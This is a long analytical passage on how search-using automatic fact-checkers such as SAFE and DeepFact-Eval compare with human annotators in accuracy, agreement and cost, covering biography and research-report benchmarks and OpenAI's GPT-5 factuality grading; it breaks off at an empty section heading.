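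The datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected show the same gap between the raw and corrected figures. Four trained annotators who answered yes-or-no questions about climate news agreed with one another 79% of the time, but their kappa was 0.57. In another dataset, experts rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the ratings were a 5, so someone who gave every summary a 5 without reading it would have matched 89% of the experts' ratings.

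Even after the correction, high agreement shows only that annotators are consistent. Zhao and colleagues' students had a kappa of 0.77, conventionally called substantial, which is good evidence that they understood the task in the same way but not that they were right. If three people check only Zamfir Arbore's own Wikipedia page, they will all wrongly reject the claim that he worked for *Românul*.

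### A better adjudication

A stronger version of the 2024 check would randomly sample facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed. The judges would see only the fact and the biography it came from, with neither label. Including agreed facts would keep the judges from assuming that every fact is disputed. It would also show how often SAFE and the annotators make the same mistake, so researchers could estimate the accuracy of each and not just the difference between them.

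Several judges should label each fact independently. Each could answer whether Wikipedia supported the fact when the annotators worked and whether the best available evidence supports it now. Wardere's memoir would get a no and a yes, so it would not have to count against the annotators. To reduce the risk of repeating SAFE's errors, the judges should trace claims to original documents where they can, rather than stopping at the first pages a search returns.

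Checking 400 disagreements instead of 100 would also narrow the interval for SAFE's lead, to between about 12 and 17 points if SAFE still won 76% of them.

It is feasible to sample from all answers, not just those where raters disagree. For *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), 11 people independently labelled random samples of model answers, and their 3,212 labels matched an automatic grader's 97.5% of the time. The task was far easier than SAFE's because the grader could compare each response with a reference answer. The human labels also served as the standard, so the study could not have shown that the grader was better than the people.

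When no error-free standard exists, statistical methods offer an alternative to rechecking the conflicts. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compare several used in medicine. One is a composite standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. Another is a latent class model, which treats the truth as unknown and estimates each test's error rate from the pattern of agreement among the tests. The simplest latent class models assume that the tests make unrelated errors. Two raters who read the same search results would break that assumption, and the model could classify their shared errors as correct.

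### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a formal test for a more modest claim, that a model can take a human annotator's place. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the one left out and how many agree with the model. Whichever has more agreement scores a point, and a tie gives a point to both.

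The model beats Anna if there is statistically significant evidence that its share of points is no more than a set margin below hers. Calderon and colleagues include the margin because the model is cheaper, and they suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the test for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and accepts the model as a replacement if it beats at least half of them.

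In their own experiments with ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine with some form of prompting. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version, doesn't require the same people to label every item, which suits long factual texts because one person can check only a few. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label, and measures how much the chance-corrected agreement changes. To pass at the default setting with three labels, a model may raise disagreement by no more than a tenth. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on restaurant reviews may fail on biographies.

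Neither test could have been applied properly to the FActScore labels, because only one person, or at most two, labeled each fact. Zhao and colleagues' 786 facts would be suitable because each has three labels.

Passing the test would still not justify the word "superhuman", because the test measures how well a model matches the annotators' judgment, including their shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the annotators' majority label. If three annotators reject the claim about Arbore and SAFE correctly accepts it, the test counts that against SAFE.

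Calderon and colleagues test whether a model outperforms people by replacing the majority with labels known to be correct and setting the margin to zero. They also count how many individuals the model beats instead of comparing averages. If a model scores 70 in an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Calderon and colleagues offer another variant for cases where a single trusted expert is available. The expert labels a sample, and the researcher checks whether the model or ordinary annotators come closer to the expert's labels. This would suit Marcus's objection. A professional fact-checker with open web access and plenty of time could label a few hundred facts, and researchers could compare both SAFE's and the Upwork freelancers' ratings with those labels. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher can make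 any model look good by choosing weak annotators for it to beat, and that their procedure can't fully prevent this. As a partial safeguard, they ask researchers to report how much the annotators agree with one another.

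## What the twentyfold cost saving compares

The saving compares the cost of rating one biography, which was $4 with people and 19 cents with SAFE, a ratio of 21 to 1. Min and colleagues paid the $4 in 2023, and Wei and colleagues reported the 19 cents a year later. The biographies averaged about 34 facts, so rating each fact cost roughly 12 cents with people and a little over half a cent with SAFE.

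The FActScore paper gives two figures for the cost of having people grade the 6,500 biographies in its larger comparison: $26,000 ($4 each) in the abstract and $65,000 ($10 each) in the conclusion. The higher figure would make SAFE more than 50 times cheaper than human grading. The $4 rate also appears elsewhere in the paper, so the $65,000 is probably a mistake.

### What the two prices include

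The $4 paid freelancers to label the facts and edit the biographies, and possibly also to correct the split into facts. SAFE doesn't edit anything, so the $4 covers some work that SAFE doesn't do.

The 19 cents covered computing and searches. One biography takes up to 170 searches and 270 calls to the language model, at five searches and eight calls per fact. It is unclear whether the price includes splitting the text into facts, but splitting would add only one call per sentence, or six to ten per biography.

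Both prices leave out setup costs. Every freelancer took a two-hour test, which at the usual rates would cost $30 to $50 a person, about as much as rating ten biographies. SAFE needed people to write and test its prompts and to check how often it was right. For that check, Wei and colleagues used labels that had cost Min and colleagues about $2,000, then judged 100 disagreements themselves.

A team that had to buy such labels to validate its rater would need to grade about 530 biographies to recover the $2,000. Using people would be cheaper for 250 biographies. For 6,500, the program would cost about $3,300 including the labels, an eightfold saving. The ratio approaches 21 only when a team grades tens of thousands of answers without revalidating the rater for a new subject or model.

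### A second measurement

Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on 18 biographies in 2025 and calculated its cost from the prices of OpenAI's models and the Serper search service. It cost 49 cents a biography, about an eightfold saving on the same $4. Their biographies were longer, with about 44 facts each. If people charged by the fact, a biography of that length would cost about $5.20, and the saving would be a little over tenfold. SAFE's cost per fact had doubled to 1.1 cents, perhaps because of a different model or different prices.

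The cost of human checking can vary even more. Zhao and colleagues had three students check every fact, at $15 an hour for about ten hours. If each student worked ten hours, the labels cost $450, or $25 a biography, and SAFE was about 50 times cheaper. If the ten hours were the total for all three, SAFE was about 17 times cheaper. So its price advantage over these better-checked labels was either much larger than the original twentyfold or slightly smaller.

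SAFE did not save time in this test. Checking one fact at a time, it took 28.7 minutes to rate a biography, compared with the 10 to 16 minutes of freelance work that $4 bought. This is easy to fix by checking many facts at once, since only the five searches for a single fact have to run in order, and each fact takes about 40 seconds.

GPT-4 Turbo averages 109 claims per LongFact answer. At that rate, rating one model on all 2,280 prompts would cost between $1,400 and $2,800 at the two measured prices, and would take nearly four months if nothing ran in parallel. Human labels at 12 cents a fact would cost about $29,000. Even the lower sums can be too much for a university group. Huang and Chen replaced Google with a copy of Wikipedia partly because of their budget.

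### Cheaper raters

In 2024 SAFE competed not only with people but also with an automatic version of FActScore, which Min and colleagues had already released. In the 2025 test, FActScore cost 2 cents a biography and took 40 seconds. SAFE cost 23 times as much, so FActScore was cheaper than SAFE by about the same factor as SAFE was cheaper than people. FActScore agreed with the students less often than SAFE did, but BAFE agreed with them more often than SAFE and cost 7 cents. The price gap between SAFE and BAFE may be slightly smaller than these figures, because BAFE's Wikipedia check uses LLaMA, an open model that has no OpenAI price, and the 7 cents presumably leaves out the hardware to run it.

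Most later attempts to cut costs reduce the number of searches or model calls. *VeriFastScore* is based on VeriScore, which needs about 60 operations for a typical answer. VeriScore makes one call to extract claims from each of 14 sentences, then runs one search and gives one verdict for each of the 23 claims it finds. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, which cuts the number of searches from 23 to 14 and their fees by 39%. A small open model trained on VeriScore's labels then processes the answer and all the search results in one pass and lists the claims with their verdicts.

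The researchers report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Their average times are 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, a ratio of only 4.5, so the 6.6 may be an average of the speed-ups for individual answers. VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label, gave 18% a different one and missed 15%. Its scores for 12 language models still correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94, so it looks more useful for ranking models than for finding the errors in a particular answer. It can also learn VeriScore's mistakes, because it is trained only on VeriScore's output.

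According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact, another rater from 2025, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and labels some from the model's own knowledge, without searching. In the version that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested, the model had to be at least 99.5% confident to label a claim this way. For the remaining claims, FaStFact reads full web pages instead of snippets, so it spends more on the difficult cases. *EAVer* (2026) also searches only when the model is unsure, and it groups related claims and stores the evidence for reuse. SAFE, by contrast, would search separately for each of ten facts about one film in a biography.

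A very low price may cover only part of the process. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a GPT model judged 27,751 medical claims for $149.82, about half a cent each. That price covered one verdict per claim, based on evidence another program had already found. It didn't include finding the evidence, which took between 5 and 24 hours with three of the study's retrieval methods, on a machine with 300 GB of memory.

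### Harder claims

Automatic checking can also cost more than the FActScore annotators did. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to check AI-written research reports, costs an estimated $1.16 a claim, about ten times what Min and colleagues paid people per fact. Each claim is a whole sentence, often a technical one, and the program may have to read many documents to judge it. Nearly nine tenths of the cost is for text the model reads rather than writes. The estimate covers only the model's fees, not the searches.

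Human checking of this material also costs far more. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the benchmark's 944 claims. Their pay averaged about $30 an hour, and if that rate applied to all the hours, each claim cost at least $12.70. On that assumption, the program is about 11 times cheaper than the experts, even though it costs about 200 times as much per claim as SAFE did per fact in 2024.

| Rater | Material | Cost per fact or claim |
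|---|---|---|
| FActScore annotators | Biographies | 10 to 15 cents |
| Three students (Zhao and colleagues) | Biographies | 57 cents, if each worked ten hours |
| SAFE, 2024 | Biographies | 0.6 cents |
| SAFE, 2025 | Biographies | 1.1 cents |
| BAFE | Biographies | 0.15 cents |
| Automatic FActScore | Biographies | 0.05 cents |
| Experts (Huang and colleagues) | Research reports | $12.70 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Research reports | $1.16 |
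| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Research reports | 21 cents |

As the last row shows, checking related claims together saves most of the money but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Spending more doesn't always improve accuracy. GPT-Researcher, a general research program that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, cost 18 cents a claim at its normal setting and 28 cents with a deeper search, which was slightly less accurate.

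Other groups reduce how much text the model reads. *DEER* (2025) divides each document into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers charge for text) and gives the model only the most relevant ones. This reduces token costs by more than 80% without lowering accuracy. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a small, cheap model first. A claim passes if that model is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it, and a larger model judges the rest. If the small model passes a false claim, the larger model never checks it.

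### What a correct label costs

These prices cover both right and wrong labels. Dividing the price of a label by the rater's accuracy gives the cost of a correct one. If SAFE was 93.3% accurate in 2024 and the annotators were 77.3% accurate, which are the highest accuracies the published results allow, a correct label cost 0.6 cents from SAFE and 15 cents from a person. The saving rises from 21-fold per label to about 25-fold per correct label.

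This is a better measure than the raw price, but it can still make a poor rater look good. A program that labels every fact "supported" costs almost nothing, and if 90% of the facts are true, it is right 90% of the time. A better way to choose between two raters is to compare the cost of each additional correct label. For example, running DeepFact-Eval on claims one at a time instead of in groups of ten adds $95 per 100 claims and gives about seven more correct labels, so each additional correct label costs roughly $13.

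For someone who wants to correct an answer, the cost per error found is even more useful. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 facts, of which 100 are false. SAFE costs 1.1 cents a fact, catches 80 of the false ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true ones. People cost 57 cents a fact, as the three students did, and are always right. The error rates are invented for the example.

| Method | Total cost | Errors found | Cost per error found |
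|---|---|---|---|
| People check all 1,000 facts | $570 | 100 | $5.70 |
| SAFE checks all, and nobody reviews the flags | $11 | 80, mixed with 90 false alarms | $0.14 |
| SAFE checks all, and people review the 170 flagged facts | $108 | 80 | $1.35 |

SAFE's labels are about 50 times cheaper than people's here, but once people review the facts it flags, finding an error is only about four times cheaper. The method also misses 20 errors, and to find them people would have to check the 830 facts that SAFE passed, at about $24 per error.

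In this example the reviewers account for nine tenths of the cost, so a cheaper rater would save little. Replacing SAFE with a program with BAFE's price and SAFE's error rates would save about $10, while halving the false alarms would save about $26, more than twice SAFE's total fee.

The cost of finding each error also rises as models make fewer of them. If only 20 of the 1,000 facts were false and SAFE's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 16 of the false facts and wrongly flag 98 true ones. Each error found would then cost about $4.80 instead of $1.35.

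## Later tests of search-using raters against people

The cost example above assumed that human checkers are always right. Later tests give a better idea of how often people are right when they check claims on the web, and whether SAFE or its successors do better.

### Biographies with the whole web open

Zhao and colleagues came closest to rerunning the 2024 comparison when they checked their own rater, BAFE. They again used facts from biographies, but three students labelled each of the 786 facts and could search the whole internet. The majority label counted as correct. The table compares three automatic raters with the majority label, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

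| Rater | Facts with the majority's label | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic FActScore | 550 | 70.0% |
| SAFE | 664 | 84.5% |
| BAFE | 702 | 89.3% |

These figures can be compared with how often the students agreed with one another. All three students agreed on 685 facts and split two to one on the other 101, so two students picked at random would agree on 91.4% of the facts. SAFE differed from the majority on 122 facts, so it contradicted all three students on at least 21. It agreed with the average student on at most 88.8% of the facts, and would reach that figure only if its 122 disagreements included all 101 split facts, where one student would have agreed with it each time. SAFE therefore agreed with the students less often than they agreed with one another. BAFE may have done as well as another student, since its agreement with the average student was between 85% and 92%,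 depending on how it labelled the split facts.

A majority vote can't show that a program is more accurate than the students, and this one also favors BAFE because Zhao and colleagues, who built BAFE, instructed the students to compare each statement with reliable sources "such as Wikipedia and Google search results", the two places BAFE searches.

### What the rise from 72% means

SAFE agreed with people on 72% of facts in 2024 and on 84.5% in this test. Several things changed besides the students' freedom to search the web, so that freedom may not explain the whole difference.

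| | 2024 comparison | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 16,011 | 786 |
| Biographies | About 505 | 18 |
| Systems that wrote them | InstructGPT, ChatGPT, PerplexityAI | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| People per fact | Usually one | Three, majority vote |
| Their sources | Wikipedia | The whole internet |
| Labels available to them | Three | Two |
| Share labelled "supported" | About 60% | About 76% |

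The last figure can be calculated from the students' Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. A kappa of 0.77 with 91.4% agreement implies that chance would have produced about 63% agreement, which happens when roughly 76% of the labels are "supported". For the FActScore labels, chance would have produced about 52% agreement. The newer biographies contained fewer errors, so two raters would have agreed by chance more often.

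If SAFE passed about as many facts as the students did, its kappa against their majority was about 0.57, compared with about 0.42 in 2024. If kappa had stayed at 0.42 with the new mix of facts, agreement would have been about 79%. On these rough assumptions, the change in material accounts for roughly 7 points of the 12.5-point rise in agreement, and other differences account for the remaining 5 or 6.

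Open web access probably accounts for some of the remainder, but the majority vote might too, because it removes many individual mistakes. Without an "irrelevant" label, people and SAFE had one less way to disagree, and SAFE may have run on a better model. With only 18 biographies, one or two unusual ones could also change the result. Researchers could test how much the sources mattered by asking people with full web access to relabel a few hundred of the original 16,011 facts.

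### Specialists and planted errors

For research reports, Huang and colleagues had a better standard than a majority vote because they knew some of the answers in advance. They recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. In a pilot, more senior researchers had often paid less attention to fine detail. Each specialist wrote six research questions in their own field, three AI research systems answered them with long reports, and the specialist chose one report from each system to check. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only about five specialists.

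The specialists checked about 40 claims from each report and labelled each one supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Each claim was a whole sentence, and it failed if any part of it failed. The selection favoured claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. Of these, 23 were true and narrow enough to confirm against the source that the report cited. The other 120 were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. For example, in a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped the names of two studies, so that each finding was credited to the wrong study. In another sentence, they changed "one in 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in 300". A third sentence listed perseverance among the factors linked to language learners'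 listening scores, and they changed it to say that perseverance was the primary factor. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that full payment depended on passing them.

Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. Only 23 claims were true, so most of the specialists' 56 mistakes came from accepting planted errors. They accepted between 33 and 56 of these, depending on how many true claims they wrongly rejected.

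The experiment shows that people with relevant training, a financial incentive and a report in their own field can overlook many subtle errors while feeling confident in their labels. The 60.8% figure does not measure an expert's accuracy on ordinary claims, however. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, so someone who caught just over half of those and accepted every true claim would be right about 87% of the time.

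The answer key seems sound. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels after the researchers revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them.

### The same specialists as auditors

In the second part of the experiment, the specialists saw a program's verdict and reasons and decided whether to change their own label. They did this three times, with a stronger program each time. They were told that both they and the programs had made mistakes, but not how good the programs were.

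| Stage | Program whose verdicts they audited | Specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 60.8% |
| Round 1 | SmolAgents, a general web-searching agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Round 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Round 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues also break down what happened to each hidden claim. Their percentages start at 60.8% and end at 80.4%, so they match the first round.

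| Specialist at first | Program | Specialist after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

These rows directly compare people with a search-using rater on the same 143 claims, with answers fixed in advance. The program was right on 104 claims, or 73%, and the specialists on 87. Where only one side was right, it was the program 40 times and the specialists 23 times. This is better evidence than the 76 wins of 2024, because nobody had to decide afterwards which side was right. But the result is small, and a lead of 40 to 23 would be only just statistically significant even if the claims were independent. They are not, because a handful of people checked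 all of them. Most of the claims were also deliberately false, which favours a program inclined to reject claims over a person inclined to accept them.

The audit helped because the two sides made different mistakes. After it, the specialists were right on 115 claims, more than either side had got right alone. They accepted the program's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they had been right. The procedure did not correct the 16 claims that both got wrong, because it sends a claim to audit only when the program disagrees with the current label.

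The programs' contribution to the final 90.9% is less clear. The specialists reviewed the same claims up to three more times, and no comparison group reviewed its labels without a program's help. Even without the programs, the specialists would probably have caught some of the errors with more time and a second look. The three audit rounds took about half as much time again as the first labelling.

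A further analysis suggests that the program's challenges did contribute, because accuracy rose with the share of them that the specialists reviewed. The researchers recalculated the results as if the specialists had reviewed only some of the disagreements and left the other labels unchanged. Accuracy after three rounds would have been 76.2% if they had reviewed a quarter of the disagreements in each round, and 89.5% if they had reviewed three quarters, which is almost as high as with all of them.

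### SAFE on research reports

Huang and colleagues also ran SAFE and several other raters, each using GPT-4.1, on all 621 claims in the test set. They merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label. In the table, precision and recall describe the rater, not the report. Precision is the share of claims the rater labelled supported that really were, and recall is the share of supported claims that the rater labelled supported.

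| Rater | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that passed every claim would have scored slightly better than SAFE. SAFE rejected about three in five of the supported claims but passed only about one in five of the unsupported ones. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, passed nearly everything.

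SAFE's 55.9% and the specialists' 60.8% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of claims. The specialists' figure covers only the 143 hidden claims, 84% of which were false, while SAFE's covers all 621, of which about 40% were unsupported. This difference in mix matters because a rater that rejects too many claims scores better when more of them are false. If SAFE had wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected hidden claims at the same rates as in the full set, it would have scored about 74% and beaten the specialists. This projection is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

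The test also puts SAFE at a disadvantage that has little to do with finding evidence. SAFE splits each sentence into facts, and the researchers counted the whole sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any of them. If a true sentence contains five facts and SAFE has an independent 85% chance of passing each one, it will pass the whole sentence only 44% of the time, close to the 40.6% in the table. A rater can be fairly good on single facts and still be bad on long technical sentences. This is also a reason not to compare the 55.9% with the 84.5% from biographies, where each fact counted separately.

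Huang and colleagues put more weight on how the evidence is spread out. A sentence in a research report rarely matches a single passage, and the relevant details may be in several parts of a paper or in several papers. Raters that read only search snippets then find no support and reject the claim. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and asks further questions about each one. With Qwen-3-32B, an open model, it still scored 72.5%, well above SAFE with GPT-4.1, so the procedure seems to matter a great deal, as well as the model.

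DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the specialists settled on the final labels after auditing it in two of the three rounds. If its output led them to accept a false label, the test counts DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct and SAFE's right answer as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that repeated audits can adapt a benchmark to the tendencies of the programs that challenge it, and they plan regular checks by experts. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since DeepFact-Eval scored 27.5 points higher than SAFE.

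### Rechecking older benchmarks

The same team also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and rechecked the claims where its verdicts differed from the published labels. One of the datasets, Factcheck-Bench, contains claims from chatbots' answers to general questions.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | What the recheck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims with abstracts as evidence) | 188 | 29 | In 12, the abstract did not justify the label. Of the other 17, experts could settle 10 and sided with the program in 4 |
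| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable claims. Experts rechecked 30 of the rest and sided with the program in 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers put 32 down to faults or ambiguities in the labels |

On SciFact, the program's estimated accuracy was 84.6% before this review and 94.7% after it. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers raised their estimate from 82% to 93%. The new Factcheck-Bench estimate doesn't match the count in the table. If the program had been right in all 32 cases, its accuracy would be 98%. An accuracy of 93% implies that they counted it as right in only 22 of them, perhaps because the other 10 had no clear answer.

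Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. SciFact labelled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract cited as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it reported a higher rate of one rare variant among patients, though that result was uncertain. Factcheck-Bench labelled as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other cases depend on interpretation. For example, the convenience store chain Lawson was founded in 1975 if the claim means the Japanese company, but the name goes back to an American dairy shop of 1939.

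A label that was once reasonable can also become outdated. One SciFact claim says that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supported it, but more recent work with longer follow-up has reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim based on that later work.

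A recheck like this can prove that particular labels are wrong and that the program's raw score is therefore too low on those items. It can't prove that the program's true accuracy is 93% because, like the 2024 adjudication, it left out the claims on which the program and the labels agreed. If 5% of the 164 agreed labels on Factcheck-Bench were wrong, accuracy would fall from 93% to about 89%.

The recheck also can't show that the program is better than the people who wrote the original labels, because they worked earlier, often under different instructions and without the program's evidence. The results also depend on the judges. Huang and colleagues rechecked the Factcheck-Bench claims themselves, though without seeing the labels, and the experts who reviewed ExpertQA could use language models as well as search engines. The program's success rate was lowest, at 4 in 10, in the test where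 experts compared two sets of evidence without being told which was the program's. Ten cases are very few, but judges are least likely to favour either side under that design.

### Research after seeing the answer

*Confirmation bias* reports a larger experiment in which people, unlike the specialists, did not gain from seeing a program's verdict. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 questions, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which they knew to be usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

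GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers ended up right on 74%, so a person who accepted every answer would have done as well as they did after 16 hours of research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. The researchers suggest that people took support for any part of the model's argument as support for its conclusion. Checking facts one at a time can lead to the same mistake, because an argument can consist mostly of true statements and still reach a false conclusion.

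Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research for each question, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help, and this group was right on 73% of the questions. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful. In the second phase of the study, people still became more confident in wrong answers, despite a $15 bonus for every correct one.

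Ten other people answered the same questions using web searches but not GPT-4's answers, and averaged 73%. This group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so its average can't show that the model's help was useless. Scores within the group varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

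Reading arguments for both possible answers to a question may help. In an earlier experiment in the same study, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5 but could not search the web. They answered 71% correctly, and the model 75%. The half who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

It isn't certain why the specialists resisted wrong verdicts better than the freelancers. They knew the subject, and they had finished their own research before they saw the program's. The freelancers made only a quick estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and did their research afterward. The specialists had also heard that both sides made errors, while the freelancers had heard that the model was usually right. Neither study separated these explanations, but a team that wants people to catch a rater's mistakes has good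 reason to have them label the claims before showing them the rater's verdicts.

The researchers also tried SAFE on questions of this kind. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turn its answer to each question into single-sentence claims that a web search could check. SAFE rated these claims, and Claude used the ratings to choose a final answer. This did no better than asking a model the question directly. A question about evidence law may depend on how a rule applies to invented events, and SAFE can confirm the rule without helping to apply it.

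### Kind of claim, time and sources

Search-using raters did best against people on claims that required a lot of reading. In their pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that people concentrated well on the first few claims in a report and then became less reliable. One difficult claim could take hours. A slight mismatch of expertise made the work slower and less accurate, for example when a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models checked a report on models that retrieve documents. A second reader from a neighbouring specialty often just deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. A program doesn't tire and can open dozens of documents for every claim.

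The advantage seems to come more from finding evidence than from judging it. When the researchers had programs audit one another, a weaker program auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did. If they are right, a rater that reads only snippets loses most of a program's usefulness on this material, which is consistent with SAFE's low recall.

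Persistence helps less when checking biographies. Many of the facts are dates, jobs and film credits that a person can check from one or two pages, and the students agreed with one another on more than nine in ten of them. The study gives no evidence that SAFE was more accurate than the students, though a majority vote couldn't have shown this even if it were true.

The effect of time is harder to assess because none of these experiments gave people different amounts of it for the same claims. The students spent up to about 46 seconds on a fact. The freelancers had about 20 minutes for a question, and claims in the research reports took more than 25 minutes each on average, including the audits. People had the most time for the hardest work, so their lower scores on it don't mean that time is useless. In the second phase of the freelancers' study, people could research a question for longer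 than 20 minutes, but few did, so a longer limit may make little difference unless people have a reason to use it.

The 14.5-point gap between SAFE and automatic FActScore suggests that access to sources has the clearest effect on accuracy, at least for programs. People presumably also lose accuracy when they are allowed to consult only one source.

The results also depend on which people are tested. The two best searchers in *Confirmation bias* scored about 15 points above their group's average, a larger gap than the one between the specialists and the first program they audited. None of the three studies recruited people for their experience as professional fact-checkers, the group Marcus had in mind. A program that does better than the average freelancer or doctoral student might still do worse than professional fact-checkers.

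## Search-using raters in developers' reports and in training

Developers rely on search-using raters to report how accurate their models are and to train new ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, is the most detailed public account of their use in reporting accuracy. It describes two tests, one on LongFact and FActScore prompts and the other on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI checked the rater against human reviewers only in the second test.

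### o3 as a grader

OpenAI uses o3, the reasoning model that GPT-5 replaced, to grade answers to the LongFact and FActScore prompts. First, o3 lists the factual claims in an answer. It then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, and checks each one with a browsing tool. OpenAI prints the instructions for both steps in an appendix.

The first set has o3 do in one request what SAFE does in several steps. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns, and o3 must skip repeats and anything from a story or poem. Each claim must also be relevant, which only means that its subject appears in the question or is related to something that does. In the worked example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims.

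The second set allows up to three searches per claim, and one source may settle several claims. The grader marks each claim true, false or unsure, and lists the pages and extracts it relied on. Before marking a claim false, it has to explain how the evidence contradicts both the claim and the original answer, so that an error in listing the claims doesn't count against the model. Checking an answer with 109 claims, GPT-4 Turbo's average on LongFact, would take 12 requests to o3, though each could involve many searches. SAFE would make more than 800 calls for the same answer. Batching may reduce accuracy somewhat, since DeepFact-Eval's accuracy fell seven points when it checked claims ten at a time.

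OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, has error rates of about 1% or less with browsing on. The table also includes some of OpenAI's results without browsing.

| Model | Browsing | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
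| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

OpenAI says that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3. The figures support this, but o3 was a weak baseline. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o had slightly lower error rates than gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets. GPT-4o may have written shorter answers. The card reports error rates per claim and omits the recall half of F1@K, so a model is not penalized for making fewer claims.

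These rates are also a poor measure of a model's knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, gpt-5-thinking was wrong 40% of the time without the web. A SimpleQA question requires one particular fact, whereas a model writing a long answer can choose facts it has high confidence in.

The grader's third label makes comparison with SAFE even harder. SAFE rejects a claim whenever it finds no support, while o3 can label a claim unsure, and the card doesn't explain how unsure claims affect the error rate. In the *VERISCORE* study, inconclusive claims far outnumbered contradicted ones. If OpenAI doesn't count unsure claims as errors, a 1% error rate is a much weaker result than 99% precision from SAFE would be.

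### The check against people

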